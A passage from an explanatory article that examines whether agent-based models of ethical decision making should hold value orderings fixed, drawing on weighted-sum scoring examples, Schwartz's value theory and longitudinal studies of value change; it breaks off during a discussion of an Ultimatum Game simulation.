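# Changing value preferences over time and context in agent-based models of ethical decision making

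## What a value ordering is and why modellers hold it fixed

Agent-based models of ethical decision making are computer simulations in which many decision makers choose between actions according to what matters to them, such as safety, privacy or fairness. Some researchers build them to understand a society, for instance how far people will comply with health rules in a pandemic. Others use a simulated population to test software that will make choices for a person before it is used, such as a phone assistant that decides whether to tell the family where its user is. In both cases, modellers usually give each simulated person a ranking of values at the start and don't change it.

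Modellers call each simulated decision maker an agent. *A hybrid simulation model of HIV program interventions* describes how each agent senses its surroundings and acts on defined decision rules, and how larger patterns, such as the way people gather in workplaces and markets, emerge from the interaction. In their editorial *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) argue that this method suits the study of values because individual choices add up to social patterns, which in turn affect individuals through their values. They add that few agent-based models yet contain values explicitly.

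An agent's stakeholders are the people it acts for or affects. In a simulation of a society, the agent usually represents a stakeholder directly and has that person's values built in.

### Values, groundings and weights

A value is a standard by which people judge what matters, and it is broader than a goal (getting home by six) or a preference between two options (the motorway over the back road). McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on making software act in line with human values and found that the literature used "value", "goal" and "preference" interchangeably. The difference matters here because preferences can change by the hour while the values behind them stay the same.

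To use a value such as "privacy", a program needs a grounding, a rule for measuring how far an action or outcome promotes that value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents the grounding of each value as a function that takes an option and returns a number. For a driver choosing a route, efficiency might be minus the travel time and sustainability minus the fuel burned. People can share a value but ground it differently. *Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, 2018) gives the example of two people who both care about the environment. One buys an electric car, and the other takes the bus because they think the batteries do more harm than petrol.

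A value ordering is one person's ranking of values by importance. Value weights put numbers on it, usually numbers that sum to 1. The standard scoring rule then combines weights and groundings:

score of an action = sum over all values of (weight of the value × degree to which the action promotes it)

The agent picks the action with the highest score. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, use such a rule to compute what an agent gains from wearing or not wearing a mask. In psychology, Shalom Schwartz (2023) similarly holds in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that how much a value contributes to an action depends on its relevance to that action and its importance to the person.

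With a weighted sum, unlike a strict hierarchy, an option can win even if it is worse on the value the agent ranks first. In the route example of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency double weight, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The highway wins because it is so much better on sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on units of measurement, so a weight tells us little unless we know the grounding it multiplies. If fuel is measured in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores halve, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the city route wins.

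### Four things that can change

Suppose a phone assistant must decide whether to share its user's location with a relative. The user weights safety at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4. Sharing promotes safety fully (+1) and damages privacy fully (−1), while not sharing scores 0 on both. Sharing therefore totals 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 and not sharing totals 0, so the assistant shares.

If the danger falls so that sharing adds only +0.5 to safety, the score becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the assistant does not share the location. The decision changes because the facts changed, even though the user's ordering is the same. If instead the danger stays as it was and the weights swap, sharing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant withholds the location because the ordering changed.

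Two other changes could lead to the same refusal. The grounding may change. A user who once counted "somebody knows where I am" as safety may come to count only help that would actually arrive, and sharing might then be worth +0.5 even though the danger is the same. The set of values may also change. For example, the user may begin to care about independence, give it a weight of 0.2, and scale the old weights down in proportion.

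| What changes | Weights | Effect of sharing | Score of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | safety 0.6, privacy 0.4 | safety +1, privacy −1 | 0.2 |
| Facts | safety 0.6, privacy 0.4 | safety +0.5, privacy −1 | −0.1 |
| Grounding | safety 0.6, privacy 0.4 | safety +0.5, privacy −1 | −0.1 |
| Ordering | safety 0.4, privacy 0.6 | safety +1, privacy −1 | −0.2 |
| Set of values | safety 0.48, privacy 0.32, independence 0.2 | safety +1, privacy −1, independence −1 | −0.04 |

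A changed choice therefore does not prove that the ordering changed. An observer who sees only that the user has stopped sharing cannot tell which of the changes took place, and a change in the facts produces the same arithmetic as a change in the grounding. The ordering can also change without altering the choice. If sharing scored only −0.5 on privacy, its total score would be 0.4 at the original weights and 0.1 after the swap, so the user would share in both cases.

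Weights can also change without changing the ordering. In the low-danger case, a user shares whenever the weight on safety exceeds two thirds. A user who gives safety 0.7 and the other value 0.3 therefore shares, while a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 does not, though both rank safety first. Models that store only a ranking cannot represent that difference.

Philosophers of technology sort value change in a similar way. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, list five types:

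- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in energy technology.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did once people living near wind turbines suffered from the noise.
- Priorities change. Car designers first protected the people in the car and later gave more attention to cyclists and pedestrians.
- The meaning of a value changes. People once understood privacy mostly as a room of one's own and now think more of data.
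- The specification changes, as when the European Union outlawed battery cages and "animal welfare" came to require different housing.

In the terms used here, the first type changes the set of values, the third changes the ordering, and the last two change the grounding. The wind turbine case looks most like a change in the known facts. These assignments are debatable. Van Der Weij and colleagues grant that the car example could count as a new specification of safety. For the same history, a model with a single value called "safety" would record a changed grounding, while a model that lists occupant safety and pedestrian safety separately would record a changed ordering.

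The choice of theory can also limit which value changes a model can represent. Van de Poel (2022) points out in *Understanding value change* that Schwartz's theory contains ten universal basic values and allows their relative importance to shift, but doesn't allow new values to be added. A modeller who adopts it would have to treat the rise of sustainability as extra weight on "universalism", the basic value that includes protecting the environment.

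### Why modellers hold the ordering fixed

The fixed-ordering assumption is that a stakeholder's value ordering is the same in every context and at every time. A context consists of the features of a situation that a model takes into account, such as the place, the people present or the risk. Modellers seldom defend the assumption at length, but there are decent reasons for it.

Holding the value ordering fixed keeps the number of parameters down. If the weights sum to 1, an agent with *m* values needs *m* − 1 numbers. The simulation by Tzeng and colleagues has 200 agents and two values, so one number per agent is enough. The simulation also has five kinds of place and four kinds of relationship between the people who meet. Separate weights for every combination would take 20 numbers per agent and 4,000 for the population, even if the weights never changed over time, and the modeller would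 have to justify them all. Psychological theory can narrow the choice further. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other, and Heidari and colleagues turn this into limits on the weights. On their scale of 0 to 100, with their preferred setting, an agent with 70 on universalism must have between 20 and 40 on its opposite, power.

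Fixed weights also make simulation runs comparable. In the mask experiment, agents explain their behaviour to those they meet, who accept or reject the explanation and respond with approval or disapproval. Tzeng and colleagues compared a society whose agents disclose everything, one whose agents disclose the rule they followed, and one whose agents disclose only what is relevant to the values of the people present. In each society, half the agents always put all their weight on freedom and half always put all of it on health. The framework does allow different weights in different contexts. Over ten runs of 30,000 steps, the average payoff was 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 respectively. Because the mix of values was the same throughout, the differences in payoff can be attributed to the explanations. If the weights had drifted, the measure of success would have changed along with the agents' behaviour,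 because the payoff is itself a weighted sum.

A fixed ordering also lets modellers pool choices across situations, which makes it possible to estimate weights from a handful of observations. In the location example, suppose nobody knows the user's weights. The user shares when danger is high, which implies a safety weight above one half, and declines when danger is low, which implies a weight below two thirds. The weight therefore lies between one half and two thirds, but only if it was the same on both occasions. Without that assumption, the first choice gives a lower limit for one situation, the second gives an upper limit for another, and neither helps to estimate the weight in a third.

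Questionnaires take even less effort. Schwartz proposed about 20 items for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, to replace an earlier instrument with 56. According to the table in the editorial by Melnyk and colleagues, three of the eight papers in the special section used data from that survey to calibrate their models, one used interviews, and the other four had no empirical data on values. With so little data, a modeller who wanted orderings that vary would mostly be guessing how they vary.

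The last reason is that the theories modellers draw on describe values apart from particular situations. Milton Rokeach, whose work on values preceded Schwartz's, asked people to rank two sets of 18 abstract values from most to least important, with no situation attached. Schwartz lists as a defining feature of values that they "transcend specific actions and situations", so honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends. McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed based their understanding of values on Schwartz, and Melnyk and colleagues report that psychological theories are also the most popular among agent-based modellers.

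The theories' support for a fixed ordering is open to doubt. Honesty can be relevant in many situations without holding the same rank in all of them, but a fixed ordering requires the same rank. Schwartz himself writes that experiences such as trauma and immigration affect people's value priorities. He also advises against survey questions tied to particular circumstances, because the answers change with conditions. On one well-known four-item scale, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists. Designing a survey to avoid this variation makes sense for measuring a person's general outlook. But a modeller who then uses the results for agents that act in offices and hospitals has weights that already exclude the effect of the situation, so their apparent independence of context is partly a product of the questionnaire.

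### What the assumption rules out

An agent with fixed weights can still behave in many different ways, because the facts it faces can change from one moment to the next. But fixed weights rule out a context-dependent ordering, in which a person ranks privacy above safety at home and safety above privacy in a strange city. They also rule out a time-varying ordering, in which the same person in the same place ranks the two differently ten years later, and any process that works by changing the ordering, such as persuasion or reflection on one's own priorities.

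*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises designers of AI systems that learn from people's stated preferences for usually treating those preferences as static and independent of other people and social norms. People learn, reconsider what they want, and sometimes set out to change their own values, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it better. Designers can keep a fixed underlying ordering by assuming that people only discover what they wanted all along, so their stated preferences change because they have better information. This assumption doesn't explain cases where a person's fully informed preferences also change, and in those cases the designer has to decide which version of the person the system should serve.

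*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that ethical preferences are rarely fully known, precise or stable, and that designers of adaptive software cannot anticipate them all. It concludes that designers should specify how a system will acquire and update these preferences while it runs, and leave "empty slots" for the preferences themselves. This approach is attractive, but someone must still write the updating rule, and the difficulty moves there.

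Bart de Bruin's model in the Computational Model Library, *Dynamic Value-based Cognitive Architectures* (2021), illustrates how changing priorities can complicate a model. Its agents change their value priorities through social persuasion and life events. To make that work, de Bruin added components that a fixed-weight model does not need. These are character traits for each agent and a set of "perception thermometers", buffers governed by those traits that stand between outside influences and the agent's priorities.

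### Change between decisions and change over years

Whether holding the ordering fixed does harm depends largely on how much time a model covers. McKinlay and colleagues distinguish three timescales. Context can change from one decision to the next. A care robot may need to attend to different values with a patient than with a nurse or a relative, and it may have only the time it takes to move between rooms to adjust. Stakeholders change more slowly, as different people become involved or the same people come to want something else. The review's example is a social media user who at first wants entertainment but later puts mental health first, so a recommender system that once suited the user no longer does. Society's values change over years, decades or even centuries. For example, men once fought duels when their honour was threatened, which would now be a crime in many countries.

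The timescale of a change does not tell a modeller which of the four kinds of change occurred or which part of the model to alter. The social media user has reordered values. The duelling case is mainly a change in grounding, since people still understand honour as a value but no longer think that shooting at someone serves it. The care robot could be responding to new facts, to a different stakeholder, or to a patient whose own ordering depends on who is in the room.

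Over generations, a society's values can change even while every individual's ordering stays fixed. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so, as van de Poel explains, collective change comes largely from one generation replacing another. A simulation can reproduce this with constant weights for each agent if agents die and new ones arrive with different weights. Many simulations have no such turnover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes one in which agents' values update but the population stays the same, and says that a fixed population is a reasonable approximation only within a generation.

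When a model covers a single afternoon's decisions, slow change in priorities hardly matters, and the main concern is that they may vary between contexts. In Heidari and colleagues' model of a fishing village, 48 steps make a year, so keeping each villager's priorities fixed for a 480-step run means assuming they don't change for ten years.

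## Whether people's value orderings change over time and between situations

Psychologists have followed groups of adults for up to 26 years to see whether their values change. Over a decade, average priorities shift a little and most people keep a recognisable ranking, though young adults change more than older ones. The values people report as important vary much more from hour to hour. It is harder to tell how much of that hourly variation is a change in their ordering, because the facts people face also change between situations.

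### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of this research uses Schwartz's theory. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise, each with its own motive. Nine fall into four groups. The tenth, hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure), lies between two of those groups, openness to change and self-enhancement.

| Group | Values | What they aim at |
|---|---|---|
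| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | independent thought and action; novelty and excitement |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | success by social standards; control over people and resources |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | safety and stability; restraint of impulses that break social expectations; keeping customs |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | the welfare of people close to us; the welfare of all people and of nature |

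In Schwartz's circle, openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Opposite values conflict because they tend to favour opposite choices. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. Complying serves conformity and security but violates self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. A person can value both independence and obedience, but someone who ranks both near the top will face this conflict repeatedly. Bardi and colleagues expect that in the long run the person will usually resolve it by changing the importance of one of the two values.

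Researchers measure these priorities with two main questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 items such as "equality", and respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their own life, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people, such as a woman who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and respondents rate how much each person is like them. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual scores. Someone who rates security 6 and averages 5 gets +1, as does someone who rates it 4 and averages 3. These centred scores measure priority, which is what a value weight should represent. With centred scores, one value can rise only if others fall.

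### Three meanings of "stable"

A claim that values are stable can mean that people keep their positions relative to one another, that the group's average stays the same, or that each person's own ranking of values stays the same. Suppose three people rate security at 2, 3 and 4, and all rate independence at 3.5. Ten years later, each rates security one point higher and independence the same. Their relative positions on security haven't changed, so the correlation between the old and new security scores is 1, but the average has risen by one point. The person who moved from 3 to 4 now ranks security above independence, while the other two keep their old rankings.

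Psychologists say that values have rank-order stability when people keep their positions relative to one another, and much of the published evidence that values are stable is of this kind. The fixed-ordering assumption is about each person's own ranking of values, which can change even when the rank-order correlation is high, as in the example.

### What happens over years

Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, measure how much people's values change over time. Bardi and colleagues ran four, with gaps of three months to two years. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed young adults three times over eight years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers an earlier stage of life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*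 (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers the longest period, using seven waves of a Dutch internet panel.

| Study | People | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation | Correlation between a person's old and new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | 811 pupils in and near Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | 0.58 to 0.68 | – |
| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australians aged 18 to 67 | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 | – |
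| *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* | adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 | average 0.66 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20 to 28 | 4 years, then 4 more | average 0.69, then 0.77 | above 0.45 for three quarters of people, then above 0.61 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 | 12 years | average 0.44 | average 0.61, median 0.70 |

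The last column is most relevant to the fixed-ordering assumption. The Dutch questionnaire yields nine values, so a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a typical (root mean square) shift of about two places per value, compared with 3.7 places for a random reshuffle. The median person therefore still has much the same top and bottom values after twelve years, though the values in between have traded places a fair amount. People differ a lot, though. A quarter of the panel had correlations below 0.47, and the average was 0.64 for Baby-boomers but 0.48 for Millennials, who were 21 on average when the study began.

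Even these figures overstate how stable an individual's own value ordering is, because people largely agree on what matters. Most rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so two strangers' rankings already correlate. In the study of adolescents, a person's whole profile correlated 0.66 with their profile three years later, but the distinctive part, what remains after removing the ranking everybody shares, correlated only 0.45. A modeller who wants agents to differ from one another relies on that distinctive part.

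Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 for three years and called their value priorities "highly stable", except for conservation among women, where stability peaked at age 50 and then fell. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, describe the same New Zealand results as showing only moderate stability. They also report that older people in that study rated conservation higher than younger people did, but that the same individuals rated it lower over the three years. A modeller who saw only the comparison between age groups would have wrongly made agents value conservation more as they aged.

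Average value scores do change, mostly in early adulthood. Leijen and colleagues estimate that over the twelve years, a Millennial woman without higher education came to rate stimulation about 0.55 points lower and security about 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale. For a Baby-boomer woman, stimulation fell by about 0.17 and security rose by about 0.18. Hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change in any generation. The Millennial estimates come from only 106 people. The panel had also shrunk to the 24 per cent who answered every wave, and these people were somewhat older and better educated than the original sample.

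Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel with a looser inclusion rule, which gave them 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over eleven years. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. The largest of these changes amounts to about a fifth of a standard deviation over a decade. In Germany, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values kept developing in both a group of 1,209 peace activists and a representative sample, but more slowly than earlier in life.

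In the two analyses of the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the difference in values between older and younger people to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of it to age. Both attribute the difference in hedonism to generation. More data from the same panel won't easily settle the disagreement, because age is the survey year minus the birth year, and no statistical model can separate the effects of all three without further assumptions. A simulation can reproduce a generational difference with fixed value orderings and a turnover of agents, but to reproduce an effect of age it has to change each agent's value weights over time.

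Most of these studies measure general values, only some of which are moral. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* is closer to ethical decision making because it measures values such as materialism and unmitigated self-interest. Over three years, the rank-order stability of these values was nearly as high as that of personality traits, while average materialism and self-interest fell. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* reports that self-enhancement among young schoolchildren fell from −0.38 to −0.79 on a centred scale over four waves, a larger change than most adults in the Dutch panel showed in twelve years.

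### Values move together

Bardi and colleagues computed how much each person's ten values had changed between surveys and checked which changes went together. In all four studies, the pattern came close to Schwartz's circle. People who came to value conformity more tended to value security slightly more and self-direction less.

The circle didn't fit the changes perfectly. Its two dimensions accounted for only 33 to 36 per cent of the variation in change, and among British students three months into their first year, stimulation and hedonism moved in opposite directions although they are neighbours on the circle. Bardi and colleagues argue that centring the scores can't explain why opposite values fall, because it forces some values down whenever others go up but doesn't determine which ones. They found similar results from changes in rank, and in the Australian study, where respondents picked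 the most and least important values from short lists and no centring was necessary.

The panel evidence suggests that when an agent comes to care more about conformity, its weight on security should hold steady or rise a little, and most of the offsetting decrease should come from self-direction. The obvious update rule, which raises one weight and scales all the others down in proportion so that they still sum to 1, would instead reduce both security and self-direction.

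### What sets a change off

In the Australian study, Bardi and colleagues asked people which life events they had been through over the two years and scored the events on an established scale, from 100 points for the death of a spouse to 20 for a change of school. People with higher scores had changed their values more. The correlation was 0.25, which explains about 6 per cent of the differences between people. Age mattered less than life events. Life events were much better at predicting how much people's values changed than which values changed. Only tradition changed reliably more after eventful years, and it rose in some people and fell in others, perhaps because such events strengthen some people's faith and destroy that of others.

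Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies and found an average change of 0.33 standard deviations. Nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (I² = 97.7 per cent), and Pop and David say this is too much variation for a single overall effect. Their largest figures, for conservation after war or terrorism (0.94) and after regional economic events (0.79), come from only three and two samples respectively.

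The direction of the pooled effects is also unclear. The effect of time is positive for both conservation (0.46) and its opposite, openness to change (0.36). Centred scores on opposite values can hardly both rise, so the figures probably measure how far values moved, not which way. If so, they overstate the change, because absolute differences average more than zero even when two surveys differ only by noise. The meta-analysis is therefore decent evidence that events affect values, but its effect sizes are a poor basis for setting a model's parameters.

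Selection may also explain the correlation between settings and values. *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2013) points out that people choose a career or a move partly because of what they already value, so their values may fit the new setting from the first day. A simulation in which police officers come to value order after they join could therefore reproduce the observed correlation through the wrong process.

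To model how values change, modellers most often have to rely on theory. Bardi and Goodwin's dual-route model distinguishes automatic from effortful change. On the automatic route, cues in a person's surroundings repeatedly activate a value, and it gains importance without the person thinking about it. On the effortful route, the person finds a reason to reconsider their priorities and deliberately revises them. Bardi and Goodwin name five triggers that can work by one route or both: priming, adaptation to new circumstances, identification with other people, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. Rokeach had earlier used the wish to be consistent in a successful intervention that made people aware of contradictions among their values or between their values and their behaviour. A simulation would represent the automatic route as a small increase in a value's importance at every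 exposure to a cue, and the effortful route as an occasional larger revision that only certain events trigger.

People's values can change quickly in a crisis, and sometimes they return quickly to their earlier levels. *Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) uses data on Australians from the three years before COVID-19, from April 2020 (2,321 people) and from the end of that year (1,442 people). The four broad groups of values were stable before the pandemic, but during it conservation became more important and openness to change became less important. In a summary for general readers, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues call the changes quick but lingering. By contrast, Finnish adolescents rated security higher for only a short time after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then returned to their earlier level, according to *Exploring shifts in values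 among urban Senegalese*.

Reversals also occur when people enter and then leave an unusual setting. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, a 2026 study, covers the time before, during and after missions. Power and hedonism rose and later declined, while benevolence declined and later rose. Panels with only two surveys could miss such changes, since a survey before launch and another long after landing might have found no difference.

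A change that reverses within months counts as value change under Bardi and Goodwin's definition, which is a change in questionnaire scores. Others would call it fluctuation around a constant level. The name makes little difference to a simulated person's decisions during the crisis, but a modeller must know whether the weights will return to their earlier levels.

### Measurement error and real change

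Much of the large apparent change behind a correlation of 0.44 over twelve years could be noise. People misread items, answer carelessly or interpret "a world of beauty" differently on different days, and this lowers the correlation even if their values haven't changed. The Dutch panel is vulnerable to this because it uses Rokeach's older items, and Leijen and colleagues had to represent stimulation by the single item "an exciting life" and power by "social recognition". *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues, 2025) validated the panel's measures and obtained usable ones for eight of Schwartz's ten values, four of which had only one or two items.

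Comparing short intervals with long ones helps separate measurement error from real change. Error should lower the correlation between people's first and second answers about equally whether the gap is one year or twelve, whereas real change should accumulate and lower it more over longer intervals. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) applies this reasoning to couples who filled in value scales when they were engaged in the 1930s and again twenty years later. It concludes that values are not perfectly stable.

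In the Dutch panel, the average rank-order correlation was 0.53 over one year, 0.53 over three years, and 0.44 over twelve. If only noise keeps the one-year correlation below 1, the correlation between people's true positions twelve years apart is about 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. That is an upper limit, because some real change must also happen in the first year. By this estimate, there is some slow change over a decade, but it is modest, and most of the apparent instability appears within the first year.

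For shorter intervals, Bardi and colleagues cite retest correlations of around 0.90 over a month and around 0.60 over two years, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite 0.75 over six weeks. If the one-month figure is the highest correlation that measurement error allows, true stability over two years would be only 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67, lower than the Dutch estimate for twelve years. The samples and questionnaires differ, and people who answer again after a month may remember their earlier answers, which would inflate the one-month figure. But the correlations also fit priorities that fluctuate over weeks and months around a slowly drifting level. Steady drift alone doesn't fit, because a drift slow enough to match the Dutch fall between one year and twelve would lower the correlation by less than 2 per cent a year, far too little to take it from 0.90 to 0.60 in two years.

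Smallenbroek and Stanciu's breakdown of the variation supports the same reading. They find that roughly half of the variation in scores lies within persons, and they describe this as value change. However, their calculation counts measurement error as within-person variation, and differences in individual trends over time account for only 1.2 to 2.4 per cent of the total variation. The rest of the within-person variation is mostly short-term fluctuation and error, in proportions that researchers cannot determine from yearly surveys.

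*Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that, over three years, other people's ratings of somebody's values were no less stable than the person's own ratings. This makes it less likely that values only appear stable because people keep describing themselves in the same way out of habit while their actual priorities change. The evidence isn't decisive, because acquaintances can also hold on to a fixed impression of someone.

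For people past their twenties in peaceful, prosperous countries, there is good evidence for letting a model shift each value by an average of up to about 0.2 standard deviations per decade. Heidari and colleagues' fishing village model runs for ten years, so it would lose little by ignoring shifts of this size if its villagers are middle-aged. Models of young adults should allow larger shifts. Among the Millennials studied by Leijen and colleagues, the importance of stimulation fell by around 0.7 standard deviations. However, that standard deviation reflects only differences among otherwise similar people and excludes measurement error, which makes the change look bigger than it would on the scale Smallenbroek and Stanciu used.

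The evidence on individual orderings is weaker. Leijen and colleagues compare people's own rankings only across the full twelve years, so there is no one-year ceiling to correct them with. Rankings can also change when the underlying scores barely move. In the Dutch data for 2008, self-direction averaged 0.417 and security 0.395. If a person's scores are that close, a slight change of mood can swap the two. A model that stores only the ranking will treat the swap as a reversal of priorities, while a model that stores weights will record only a small change.

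### One ordering or many

The panels ask people about their lives in general, but Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued in *The Dynamics of Value Systems* (1996) that people don't carry a single value system from one issue to the next. They had people rank values as general guiding principles and then again with a particular issue in mind, such as abortion or the environment, and the rankings differed. In their view, people construct an ordering to suit the issue, so it is a mistake to ask for someone's one true ranking.

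*Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* reports a survey with a similar design, in which respondents described their values both "usually in life" and during the pandemic, on scales from 0 to 100. Conservation averaged 50.6 in usual life and 61.0 during the pandemic, a gap of almost 0.6 standard deviations. That is about three times the largest average shift that Smallenbroek and Stanciu's rates imply for a decade. Self-transcendence hardly differed, at 81.1 and 82.3. Some of the gap in conservation may come from the survey's design, since respondents who answer twice can infer that the researchers expect a difference.

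Defenders of general values reply that the ordering stays constant while situations activate different parts of it. *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a distinction between value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, and value states, which are what matters during a particular act. For example, a person who values benevolence highly is quicker to respond when somebody needs help, but isn't benevolent all day long.

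In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) measured value states by sending prompts to the phones of 374 Poles, mostly young women, seven times a day for a week. Participants wrote down what they had been doing for the past fifteen minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. Then they rated, from 1 to 4, how important each of nine goals had been to them during the activity, such as to "avoid danger" or to "enjoy yourself".

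Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, found that value states in the 13,873 reports varied more within persons than between them. The typical ranking of value states also differed substantially from the typical ranking of value traits. Skimina and colleagues conclude that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on a person's general priorities. Much of the variation made sense given what people were doing. Among the freely chosen acts in which avoiding danger mattered unusually much, 21 per cent were journeys by car, bus, train or plane. Watching television was the most common act when enjoyment mattered unusually much, and preparing for school was the most common when doing better than others did. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of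 value traits and value states*, repeated the exercise at three points five to seven weeks apart and found that the way value states relate to one another was stable, which random answers would not produce.

None of this shows that people reorder their values between situations. A bus passenger who says that avoiding danger was very important may give safety the same weight as before and simply be in a more dangerous place. In the terms used earlier for the phone assistant, the facts have changed but the weights may not have. The question "how important was it to you" measures a value's weight and its relevance together, and the two can't be separated in the answers. The wording of the questions is also a problem. Skimina and colleagues measured power as gaining "some advantage for yourself", which participants connected most often with eating, followed by sleeping. The researchers acknowledge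 that this isn't what the theory means by power, so at least part of the gap between the two rankings comes from the questions.

The two accounts are closer mathematically than they sound. The activation account adds one factor to the standard scoring rule:

contribution of a value = weight × activation in this context × degree to which the action promotes it

Multiplying a value's weight by its activation gives a context-dependent weight, which Seligman and Katz's account requires. But if each context activates values in the same way for everyone, people keep their positions relative to one another across contexts. Suppose Ann weights safety at 0.6 and privacy at 0.4, Ben has the reverse, and being at home doubles the activation of privacy. At home, Ann's effective weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.8 for privacy, so her ordering flips. Ben's are 0.4 and 1.2. Ann still leans more towards safety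 than Ben does, and under shared activation she will do so in every context. If people instead build a separate ordering for each context, Ben could be the more safety-minded of the two at work and the less safety-minded at home.

Testing that difference requires the same people to rate the same values across the same contexts, with similar stakes. Experience sampling doesn't provide this, because everyone does different things during the week. The test would be worthwhile because a model with shared activation needs far fewer parameters. In the mask simulation by Tzeng and colleagues, it would need 200 weights and 20 activation ratios instead of 4,000 separate weights.

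Contexts can also differ in which values are relevant. Enrico Liscio and colleagues (2021) developed Axies, a method for finding the values relevant to a particular policy question, because they considered general lists such as Schwartz's too abstract for this. Annotators read citizens' comments on the policy, which a language-processing program selects one at a time to show them a wide range of opinions. Each annotator lists the values they recognise, and the group then merges the lists. The method produced different lists for energy policy and for the relaxation of COVID-19 measures. Axies identifies the set of values but not their ordering, so a modeller who uses its list still has to find out how each stakeholder ranks the values.

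## Agents with fixed value weights whose choices still vary

An agent whose value weights never change can still choose differently from one day to the next, even with the same options. It may have learned what others expect of it, or it may turn to a value it has recently neglected. Modellers have built both kinds of agent, and the results give some idea of how much choices can vary while the order of the agent's values stays fixed.

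### Fixed values and learned norms in a bargaining game

In the Ultimatum Game, two players divide a sum of money. The proposer demands a share, and the responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) found in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* that, across 37 papers, proposers offered an average of 40 per cent of the sum and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers.

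Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, simulated players who weigh wealth against fairness. Each agent's two weights add up to 2, and the modellers draw the difference between them from a normal distribution. With 1,000 units to divide, the groundings are:

satisfaction of wealth = money received / 1,000

satisfaction of fairness = 1 − |500 − money received| / 500

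An even split therefore satisfies fairness fully, and taking everything doesn't satisfy it at all. The standard weighted sum works badly with these groundings. As a proposer's demand rises above 500, fairness falls twice as fast as wealth grows, so an agent demands exactly half unless it weights wealth more than twice as heavily as fairness, in which case it demands everything. People mostly demand something in between. Mercuur and colleagues got closer to this by dividing instead of multiplying:

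dissatisfaction = weight of wealth / satisfaction of wealth + weight of fairness / satisfaction of fairness

The proposer chooses the demand that leaves it least dissatisfied. The published formula adds a constant to both denominators to keep them above zero. Each further loss of a value adds more dissatisfaction than the last. An agent with equal weights demands about 586. A responder compares the split with rejection, which counts as perfectly fair but brings no wealth.

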